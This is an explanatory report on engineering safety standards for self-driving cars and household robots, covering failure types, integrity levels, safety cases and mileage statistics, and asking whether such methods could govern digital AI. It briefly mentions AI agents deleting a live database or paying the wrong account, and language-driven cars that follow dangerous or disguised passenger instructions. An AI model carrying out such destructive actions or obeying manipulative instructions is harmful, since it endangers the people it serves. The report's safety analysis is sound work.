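# Safety standards for self-driving cars and home robots, and whether similar standards could govern digital AI systems

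## What do safety standards do, and what counts as a failure when software is in charge?

Safety standards are published documents that set out how manufacturers should identify the ways a product could hurt people, reduce the danger, and show that they have done so. They exist for kettles, lifts and aircraft, and engineers have more recently written them for driverless cars and household robots, which move among people under the control of software. A driverless car runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving without a human, within stated conditions. Household robots range from vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers to the first humanoids.

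Digital AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, produce text, code or transactions and control no machine of their own. Whether the methods engineers use for cars and robots could also govern these systems depends partly on fairly old distinctions in safety engineering, beginning with the difference between a standard and a law.

### Standards, regulations, certificates and tests

Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022) reproduces the World Trade Organization's definitions of a standard, which is a document from a recognised body with which compliance is voluntary, and a technical regulation, with which compliance is mandatory. Governments issue regulations. Committees write standards, often under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are federations of national standards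 bodies. Companies and consumer groups can take part in writing standards. A standard becomes compulsory once a regulation cites it.

A test determines a characteristic of a product, such as its braking distance, and a laboratory usually performs it. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that the product meets specific requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* says that ISO issues no certificates, so a company that wants one must go to an outside certifier. Accreditation bodies vouch for the competence of certifiers and laboratories. According to ISO, an organisation called the Global Accreditation Cooperation provides the framework for this. These checks cover only the written requirements, so a product can pass every test and hold a valid certificate but still hurt someone because of a hazard overlooked by the committee that wrote them.

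Countries also differ on when the authority checks a product. Under type approval, which the European Union uses for cars, an authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for cars, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards and relies mainly on recalls to fix problems. Type approval can stop a bad design before it reaches the street, but only if the authority knows what to test for, which is difficult with a new kind of machine. Self-certification lets makers sell new designs sooner, but it exposes the public to more risk while makers and regulators are still learning about them.

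### Hazard, risk and what people will accept

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that draft standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and what chance there is of avoiding or limiting the harm.

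A robot lawnmower's blade is a hazard, and the harm could be a severe injury to a child's foot. The probability of that harm depends on how often children play on the lawn while the machine runs, how often its sensors miss a foot, and whether the child can get out of the way. A manufacturer can work on any of these factors, but ISO/IEC rank the remedies. Designers should first try to remove or reduce the hazard, for example with a blade that folds away on contact. Guards and protective devices come next, and instructions to the user come last, since guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Designers must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a toddler trying to ride the mower.

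No product is free of risk. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk, which they also call acceptable risk, is the level that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. They advise saying "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because people hear "safe" as a promise. Engineers can estimate a risk, but they cannot calculate how much of it is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in critical software, treat that threshold as a social and political matter in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They mention a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. They give no source for the figure, so it is better read as a sign of the direction of public feeling than as a measurement.

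### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a period of time and under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety at length. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule all year while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

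In the opposite case, a shutdown valve keeps closing when nothing is wrong, which stops production but hurts nobody. In their lecture slides *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand class this as a "safe failure", one that can interrupt production or service without reducing safety.

Engineers often make a machine safer by letting it stop, at the expense of some reliability. But whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. Leveson points out that on an aircraft carrier even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing, because there is little traffic and going round again is nearly always harmless. At a busy city airport, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway. A driverless car that halts whenever its software is uncertain has the same problem, because halting may be fine on a quiet street but dangerous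 on a level crossing. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the stable state that the car should reach when it cannot continue safely, and choosing that state well is part of the driving task.

### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, classifies failures by their cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a manufacturer can work out the failure rate by observing thousands of them. A simple remedy is to install two. If each part fails on one trip in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip only once in a million trips.

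A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake in the specification, code, installation or operating procedures, and only a change to the design or process can eliminate it. In Lundteigen and Rausand's account, someone makes an error that may go unnoticed for years, until a condition triggers it and the item fails. The item will fail again whenever that condition returns. IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic. Software doesn't wear out because, as Leveson describes it, it is the design of a machine without its physical form.

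Running two copies of the same program therefore does not protect against its own mistakes. Both copies receive the same input and fail together, so a program that fails on one trip in a thousand will still fail that often with a second copy installed. This is called common-cause failure. In a fleet of ten thousand cars with identical software, if one car mishandles a road layout, any other car that meets it under the same conditions will mishandle it too. Adding a second program, written independently, does help, but it is hard to say by how much because, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, nobody can simply assume that the two will fail independently. Identical software does make repairs easier, since one correction can fix every copy. This is why the robotaxi company Waymo has been able to carry out recalls as software updates.

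It still makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, that input may occur at random. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

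### Accidents in which nothing fails

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and the movement produced stray signals in the leg sensors, as expected. The software treated those signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the requirements did not say to ignore the leg sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the ground.

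Leveson concludes that no component failed. Under the classifications that Lundteigen and Rausand present, the same event would be a systematic failure, because an inadequate specification counts as a software fault. The disagreement is over the meaning of "failure", and the wider usage is more convenient for cars and AI. Leveson's narrower usage still matters in practice, because a team looking for broken parts or coding errors on the lander would have found none.

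Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years came from faulty coding of correct, complete and safe requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that arose because the software departed from its safety requirements. The problem was in the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. These claims call for some caution, because almost any bad outcome can be redescribed afterwards as a missing requirement. Better evidence comes from a study by Lutz, which Leveson cites in *Engineering a Safer World*. Lutz examined 387 software errors found in testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, before any accident could bias the analysis. The hazardous errors arose mostly from gaps in the documented requirements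 and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

Car engineers have separate standards for two kinds of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers cases where a car has no fault but its system still interprets the road incorrectly.

### The chatbot with no brakes

Leveson argues in Communications of the ACM that nobody can assess software apart from the system it controls, because that is where the harm happens. Software itself only releases bits and, as she writes, "cannot catch on fire or explode". Her argument counts against the claim people sometimes make that a digital AI system has "no physical failure mode", and that the engineering of cars and robots therefore seems not to apply to it because it has no brakes or arms.

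Leveson describes such a system as a loop. A controller sends commands to actuators, the actuators act on some process, and sensors report back. The most common cause of unsafe commands is that the controller's model of the process is wrong, as when a pilot does not realize the aircraft is stalling or a driver has not seen a pedestrian. Leveson adds that a person can fill any of these roles, including the actuator's. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, and the person swallows the dose it suggests. The person was the actuator, and the injury is physical. An AI agent, meaning a digital AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, can act without a person as the actuator. It can pay the wrong account, or delete a live database that it has mistaken for a test copy.

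The slogan is right that software doesn't wear out, but software can still cause harm. The servers it runs on do break, but this usually causes an outage, which is a safe failure unless somebody was depending on the service. The remaining risk is misjudgement, which can also make a driverless car fail when all its parts are working.

The older safety definitions need some broadening to cover digital harms. Psychological injury fits fairly easily under damage to health, but an emptied bank account is an awkward fit for ISO/IEC's "damage to property". Leveson's definition of an accident in *Engineering a Safer World* already includes financial losses and lost information. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss distress from widespread interaction with a language model, and observe that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

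Systematic failure is also a little different in a learned model. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next, but every copy has the same odds of going wrong. Repair is messier too, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers instead train the model further. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that such fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and makes earlier safety evidence obsolete. This is already a problem for self-driving cars, which use learned models to predict what other road users will do.

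### Failure under which conditions?

Leveson also points out that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is then acceptable, which is very relevant to AI. The car industry deals with this by writing down an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which developers designed a system to operate. For instance, the domain might be the streets of one city, below a certain speed, without snow. Claims about the car's safety apply only inside that domain.

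The domain also helps to separate the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineers' association, has defined. At level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the human watches the road throughout and remains the driver. A level 3 system does the driving within its domain, but a human must take over on request. A level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and a level 5 system has no domain limits. Tesla's Autopilot is level 2 and Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. At level 2, safety depends heavily on whether the driver still pays attention after an uneventful hour, and whether the car can detect when they don't. Level 4 has no driver, so safety depends on the software's judgement, including its ability to detect that it is leaving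 its domain.

This protection is weaker for household robots. The maker can limit a robot's weight, speed and force, and can say what it is for, but cannot choose the home it will work in. ISO/IEC note that a home may lack the training and protective equipment that control risk in a workplace, and that the people nearby may be very young or very old.

For digital AI, the difficulty is greatest with general-purpose models, because developers build them for many tasks and cannot list their eventual uses in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. They argue that whoever builds an application on a general-purpose model, rather than the model's developer, has to describe the environment and find the hazards. For example,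 a hospital that turns such a model into a triage tool can write down who will use the tool and what could go wrong, which the company that trained the model mostly cannot do.

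## How do the engineering standards for self-driving cars work?

Developers of driverless cars draw on four main standards. ISO 26262 (2011, revised in 2018) covers faults, and ISO 21448 (2022, after a preliminary version) covers misjudgements by a car that has no fault. UL 4600 (2020) covers the overall argument that a car with no driver is safe enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers components that learn from data. Each later standard addresses something an earlier one left out but doesn't replace it, so a single car may fall under all four.

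### From three scores to a safety level

ISO 26262 adapts the industrial standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers first describe one function of the car, such as power steering, and list the ways it could go wrong. They then imagine each malfunction in a range of driving situations and score the outcome on three scales. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes these scales.

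Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a given driving situation, so ordinary motorway driving scores high even if the fault is very rare. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means an average driver would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

If none of the scores is zero, engineers can add them up. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the most demanding. Nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Any lower total gets the label "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

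| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The steering turns by itself at motorway speed | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| The hill holder lets the car roll back slightly | S2 | E3 | C1 | 6 | QM |

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) reached the same two levels in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the American road safety regulator. The scores in the first row are certain, because a D requires the top score on all three scales, but those in the second row are illustrative. A hill holder keeps the car still on a slope while the driver's foot moves from the brake to the accelerator. It is close to a comfort feature, since the driver can press the brake again if it lets go. Brewer and colleagues point out that even a potentially fatal hazard can get a level as low as A or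 QM if the situation is rare enough or the driver can easily deal with it.

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended self-steering", and every requirement and component that serves the goal inherits its level. Engineers can lower the level of individual components by using two in place of one, provided that either could do the job alone and that they are sufficiently independent.

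Schildbach gives the hardware target for level D as 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), or one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the same figure in its comparison of industries. At that rate, a million cars that each drove for 300 hours a year would have about three dangerous failures a year in total. Levels B and C allow ten times as many.

These targets apply only to random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, so ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for them and instead grades the methods developers should use. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) shows that the only highly recommended way to handle software errors at level C is graceful degradation, in which the system drops less important functions and keeps the vital ones. At level D, developers should also run independent redundant software in parallel.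 A team that follows every recommendation has good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it has no measured failure rate for its software. Components with a long record of use can bypass the process, but at level D Schildbach puts the permitted incident rate at one in a billion hours, which very few products could demonstrate.

### When nobody can take the wheel

Controllability depends on a person noticing the problem and reacting. Brewer and colleagues analysed automated lane centring, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They rate a sudden loss of the function at level B if an attentive driver is ready to steer, but at level D if the driver has stopped paying attention or the car is at automation level 3 or above. The fault and the possible crash are the same in both cases. A change in controllability from C1 to C3 would produce this jump from B to D.

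There was good reason to consider inattentive drivers separately. In simulator experiments, people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer than usual to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. In other studies, drivers needed around ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres.

Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the 2011 edition on how to score controllability at automation levels 4 and 5, where the car may not have a steering wheel. They took the cautious approach and used C3 throughout. Schildbach also expects C3 for automated vehicles, and therefore high integrity levels for most of their safety goals. But if every malfunction is scored C3, the score can't distinguish one that the car could easily handle by pulling over from one that leaves it stranded in the fast lane.

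ISO 26262 also relies on the driver to take over when a function fails. In a conventional car, the usual response to a fault is to switch the faulty function off, because the driver can then steer or brake without it. A driverless car has no one to take over, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a first fault. In one common arrangement, the system compares commands from three controllers and can block one that differs from the other two. The steering motor and power supply must also keep working after a fault, because the controllers can't steer the car if its only steering motor has failed.

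In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose a way to fill this gap. Their main replacement for the driver's reaction is "transferability", the probability that the vehicle can switch to a backup and reach a safe stop before a fault causes harm. Engineers would measure it by deliberately injecting faults. They would also compare the result with what the vehicle was designed to do, because a truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so when the shoulder is blocked. The proposal also includes "predictability", or how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do, since they may now be the only people able to get out of the way. These measures would supplement ISO 26262, and their pass marks still need calibrating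 for each type of vehicle and setting.

### A car with no fault that still misjudges the road

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on several of these standards, and the lawyer William Widen write that ISO 26262 rests on a deeper assumption, that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. This assumption works fairly well for an airbag, whose designers can describe what it should do, but much less well for a car that has to interpret a city street through cameras and radar.

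In one example, a robotaxi was following an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's software detected both halves of the bus, but it tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Under ISO 21448, this would be a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification (nobody considered buses that bend) or a performance limit (the camera can't see through fog). The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, in this case the articulated bus.

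Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not hazardous** | They have checked that the car copes | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Hazardous** | They know that the car can behave dangerously | The car can behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

The bending bus began in the bottom right. It moves to the bottom left once engineers know about it. They can then improve the tracking software, restrict where the car drives, or show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. If the fix works, the scenario moves to the top left. Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas, especially the unknown one.

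*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the order of work. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and search for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. If they think the design is good enough, they plan tests for known scenarios, then unknown ones. After release, they monitor whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

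Developers test for unknown scenarios by sampling, much as someone might estimate how many typos are left in a book by proofreading random pages. They vary traffic, weather and speeds at random in simulation, or drive long distances on public roads, and track how often something new and dangerous turns up. If this rarely happens, they can put a statistical limit on what remains undiscovered, though only for roads and conditions like those they sampled. Working out how much driving this takes is a separate and difficult problem.

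Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the areas on the chart represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. A team could eliminate a thousand rare problems and leave one that kills people every week. They also warn against treating related conditions as independent when calculating how often they occur together. Suppose that a car spends 5 per cent of its time near schools and that low sun dazzles its camera 2 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two suggests that both happen together 0.1 per cent of the time, but if the school run coincides with sunrise in winter, the true figure could be several times higher. ISO 21448 requires developers to take such connections into account. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that representative figures require data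 from customers' own cars.

According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. It doesn't specify how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how often they may occur, so developers have to choose and defend their own acceptance criteria. A single limit probably wouldn't suit both a slow campus shuttle and a lorry on a motorway, but without one, two companies can both follow ISO 21448 while accepting quite different risks.

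Koopman and Widen also doubt that developers can write a complete enough specification before release, as ISO 21448 assumes, because new things keep appearing on open roads. They add that a claim of safety inside an operational design domain is only useful if something keeps the car inside it. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a driverless car has to recognise the limits of its domain itself, and respond safely if a sudden storm puts it outside them halfway through a trip.

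### Putting the whole argument in writing

Engineers can handle each hazard well and still produce a dangerous car, because a thousand small risks may add up to a large one. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks from unrelated hazards. It also defines harm only as injury to people. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, covers damage to property and the environment as well, and strongly recommends adding up the risk for the entire vehicle.

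Under UL 4600, the developer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." A company can use whichever sensors, computers and software it likes, but it has to follow UL 4600's rules in explaining why the result is safe.

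A safety case has three ingredients. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is something like a test result or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones. A very small part of a safety case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The car yields to pedestrians at night
       (lit city streets, up to 50 km/h)
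|
ARGUMENT: To yield, the car must see the person,
          predict their path and brake in time,
          and it must stay on lit streets
|
+-- CLAIM 1: It sees pedestrians early enough to stop
|     EVIDENCE: night tests with dummies in dark clothes;
|               recordings from city streets
|
+-- CLAIM 2: It predicts when people will step out
|     EVIDENCE: predictions compared with what
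|               pedestrians in the recordings did
|
+-- CLAIM 3: It can brake even after a single fault
|     EVIDENCE: ISO 26262 analysis; injected faults
|
+-- CLAIM 4: It avoids streets where the lights are out
      EVIDENCE: tests of the software that checks
                the operational design domain
```

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. Someone might ask whether all the dummies were standing up, since such tests would provide little evidence about wheelchair users or people who have fallen. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers must record defeaters and address them explicitly. In this case, they could run more tests or admit that claim 1 holds only for upright people.

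The more serious danger is that nobody thinks of the fallen pedestrian at all. Most of UL 4600's 281 pages are therefore lists of prompts, which Koopman describes as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things". They include lightning striking a moving car, and a black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt. UL 4600 grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers can leave out prompts that don't apply to their vehicle. The prompts can't list everything, but they let a new company benefit from problems others have already run into.

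Someone who didn't write the safety case must then assess it. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that this assessor has to be independent but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team do the detailed technical assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the safety case or receive a certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, only the people in the room know about it.

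If a safety case is meant to reassure the public, internal auditing and confidentiality are weaknesses. An employee who audits an employer's argument may be honest but still share the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Developers also have a lot of freedom to decide what "safe" means, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. However, confidentiality makes it easier for developers to write down their own doubts, and a regulator could still demand to see the document.

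A safety case written before release is partly a prediction, and safety performance indicators check it. An indicator is a measurement, normally with a limit, attached to a specific claim. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 23 metres to stop. So for claim 1, the company could count how often its cars first detect a pedestrian in plain view at less than 23 metres, which would reveal a problem much sooner than counting crashes. If these late detections are more common than the safety case assumed, the claim is wrong and the company has to act, even if no one has been hit.

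UN regulators use the term more broadly, for any measure of safety in operation. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the website GlobalAutoRegs, divides these measures into lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators, such as near misses. Researchers tested some leading indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These scores are quite good for such simple measures, but the recordings are of human drivers, and a driverless car might keep a safe distance and still crash for a different reason.

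### Components that learn from examples

None of this explains what to do about claim 1 if the pedestrian detector is a neural network. ISO 26262 requires developers to specify what each piece of software should do and verify that it does. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is the main reason developers train a network on millions of images. The images effectively become part of the specification, so errors in them can cause errors in the car.

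ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two ISO standards to such components. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Developers first have to decide where it applies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a scheme in which ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 continues to cover the conventional parts of the car.

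The work then follows a cycle described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Developers start the assurance argument and write safety requirements for the AI system before they train anything. To write these, they must define the inputs the system should handle, which for the detector might include rain, headlight glare, and people carrying umbrellas. They then collect and manage the data, develop the model, and test it. Any weakness found on the road leads to new requirements.

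Much of the effort goes into the data. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), developers have to check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitor the model while it is running. For the night-time detector, quality would include whether the people labelling the images marked every pedestrian, even those half hidden by parked cars. Coverage would include whether there are enough images of children, wheelchair users and people in dark coats. The model can also make errors that conventional software doesn't. It can overfit, which means it performs well on images like those it was trained on and badly on others. The world can also change after training, as when electric scooters arrive in a city. Ullrich and colleagues describe software that compares the car's sensor data with the training data and detects when they have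 come to differ too much, so that the car can slow down or stop.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for each learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. Setting these targets is very hard in practice. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred, and this is dangerous only if it misses the same person in five images in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen in one out of ten billion five-image sequences. But they are not independent, because a dark coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause one in the next. The true rate could be anywhere between one in ten billion and one in a hundred, and only data on how the misses cluster can narrow it down.

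*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* notes that developers may also need to adjust the requirements if the AI system can't meet them. This is reasonable if the company compensates, for example by keeping the car off unlit roads or adding a second sensor. It is a bad sign if the company changes only the requirements, and an assessor who looks only at the final safety case may not be able to tell that this happened.

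### One model for the whole drive

The claim tree for pedestrians has separate branches for seeing, predicting and braking, and many driverless cars have separate software for each. Developers are increasingly interested in end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model takes in the camera images and decides how to drive. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper about these systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, they can respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they rely less on detailed maps. Japan is concerned that they are black boxes, which makes it difficult to see how they reach a decision, reproduce their behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident.

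All three problems make the standards harder to apply. If the car doesn't yield, engineers may not be able to tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected them and predicted that they would wait, so they don't know which insufficiency to look for under ISO 21448. If they can't reproduce the failure, they will struggle to show that a fix has worked. The fix usually involves further training the model that also handles roundabouts, motorways and everything else, so earlier evidence about those may no longer hold. Developers can still test the complete car, but they lose the evidence about its parts that made the original argument persuasive.

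One partial solution is to surround the model with conventional software, such as an emergency brake that uses radar and can overrule the model. Engineers can analyse the brake under ISO 26262 in the normal way. The brake will catch some errors, such as driving straight at a stopped lorry, but it won't help much with subtler ones, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist who then has to swerve.

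Japan proposed that the working group identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules. The same month, the Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage their AI, including data, testing and changes to the model, without requiring product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each update. This would suit models that change every few weeks, but it would give the authorities less direct evidence about any particular version.

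Some newer driving models also accept instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with text and produce both driving actions and explanations. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is behind it. A hazard analysis in the style of ISO 26262 starts from malfunctions, but in this case the danger comes from the car following the instruction.

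Their solution is to extend the hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless. They provide two reusable templates for the safety case, one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would be safe from bad ones but useless. Whether an instruction is safe can depend on the driving situation, so the templates split each claim into situations such as intersections, lane changes and reversing.

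Yu and colleagues tried the templates on SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. The case study shows that developers can organise an argument this way, but results from a simulator are weak evidence about real streets. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions for future work, so their templates don't yet deal with a passenger who makes a dangerous request sound harmless. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers putting language models into cars and finds gaps in the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or getting a model to act on the values that people intend. Language models can also be slow to respond, and a late steering command can be as bad as a wrong one. The paper judges the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete on both points.

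## How much driving would prove a self-driving car safe, and what have the fleets shown?

The most direct way to test whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it a long way and count how often people get hurt. Serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a short record without one proves very little. The distance needed can largely be calculated.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet kills people at an average rate of λ deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without killing anyone is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is tiny. When n is large enough that this chance has fallen to 5 per cent, a fleet that dangerous would very probably have killed someone. If there have been no deaths by then, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ.

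```
e^(−λn) = 0.05
    λn  = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
     λ  ≈ 3/n
```

After n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, two RAND Corporation researchers, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time.

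Driving those 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to answer harder questions and to assess more common events.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no events at all) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
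| What the rate is, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A developer willing to accept a 50 per cent chance would need 5 billion miles to detect the improvement in deaths. For an improvement of only 5 per cent, the total rises to 215 billion miles, because the distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates. Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate, and so are reductions in injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

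The 12.5-year figure also depends on the size of the fleet. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the distance in six weeks, and calls widespread deployment "the true test". But a company would have to put 10,000 unproven cars among the public to find out whether they are safe enough to be there.

Some safety researchers think the calculation is too pessimistic, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher whose team revisited the RAND problem argues for measuring how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. If a car must be either ten times safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and it covers 100 million miles without a death, someone who began 90 per cent sure that it was safer should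 now put the chance that it is more dangerous at about 1 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that it was more dangerous should still put that chance at 53 per cent. Over distances like this, the verdict still depends heavily on the engineering evidence gathered before the driving, and the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Aviation engineers had already faced a harder version of this problem. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software with a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. They also showed that redundancy doesn't remove the need for such long tests, since engineers would need about as much testing to establish that the redundant programs fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini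 similarly showed that year that someone who has watched a system run for a thousand hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of surviving the next thousand.

The safety target for cars is about 270 times less demanding than the aviation figure. At 25 miles an hour, one death per 92 million miles is one per about 3.7 million hours. A large fleet can therefore eventually collect enough evidence about deaths, but only after the cars are on the road.

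### Testing without waiting for a crash

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence before release, and suggested simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes. Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because most miles are uneventful. A car may travel for months before a child runs out from behind a parked van, but engineers can stage that with a dummy dozens of times a day on a test track.

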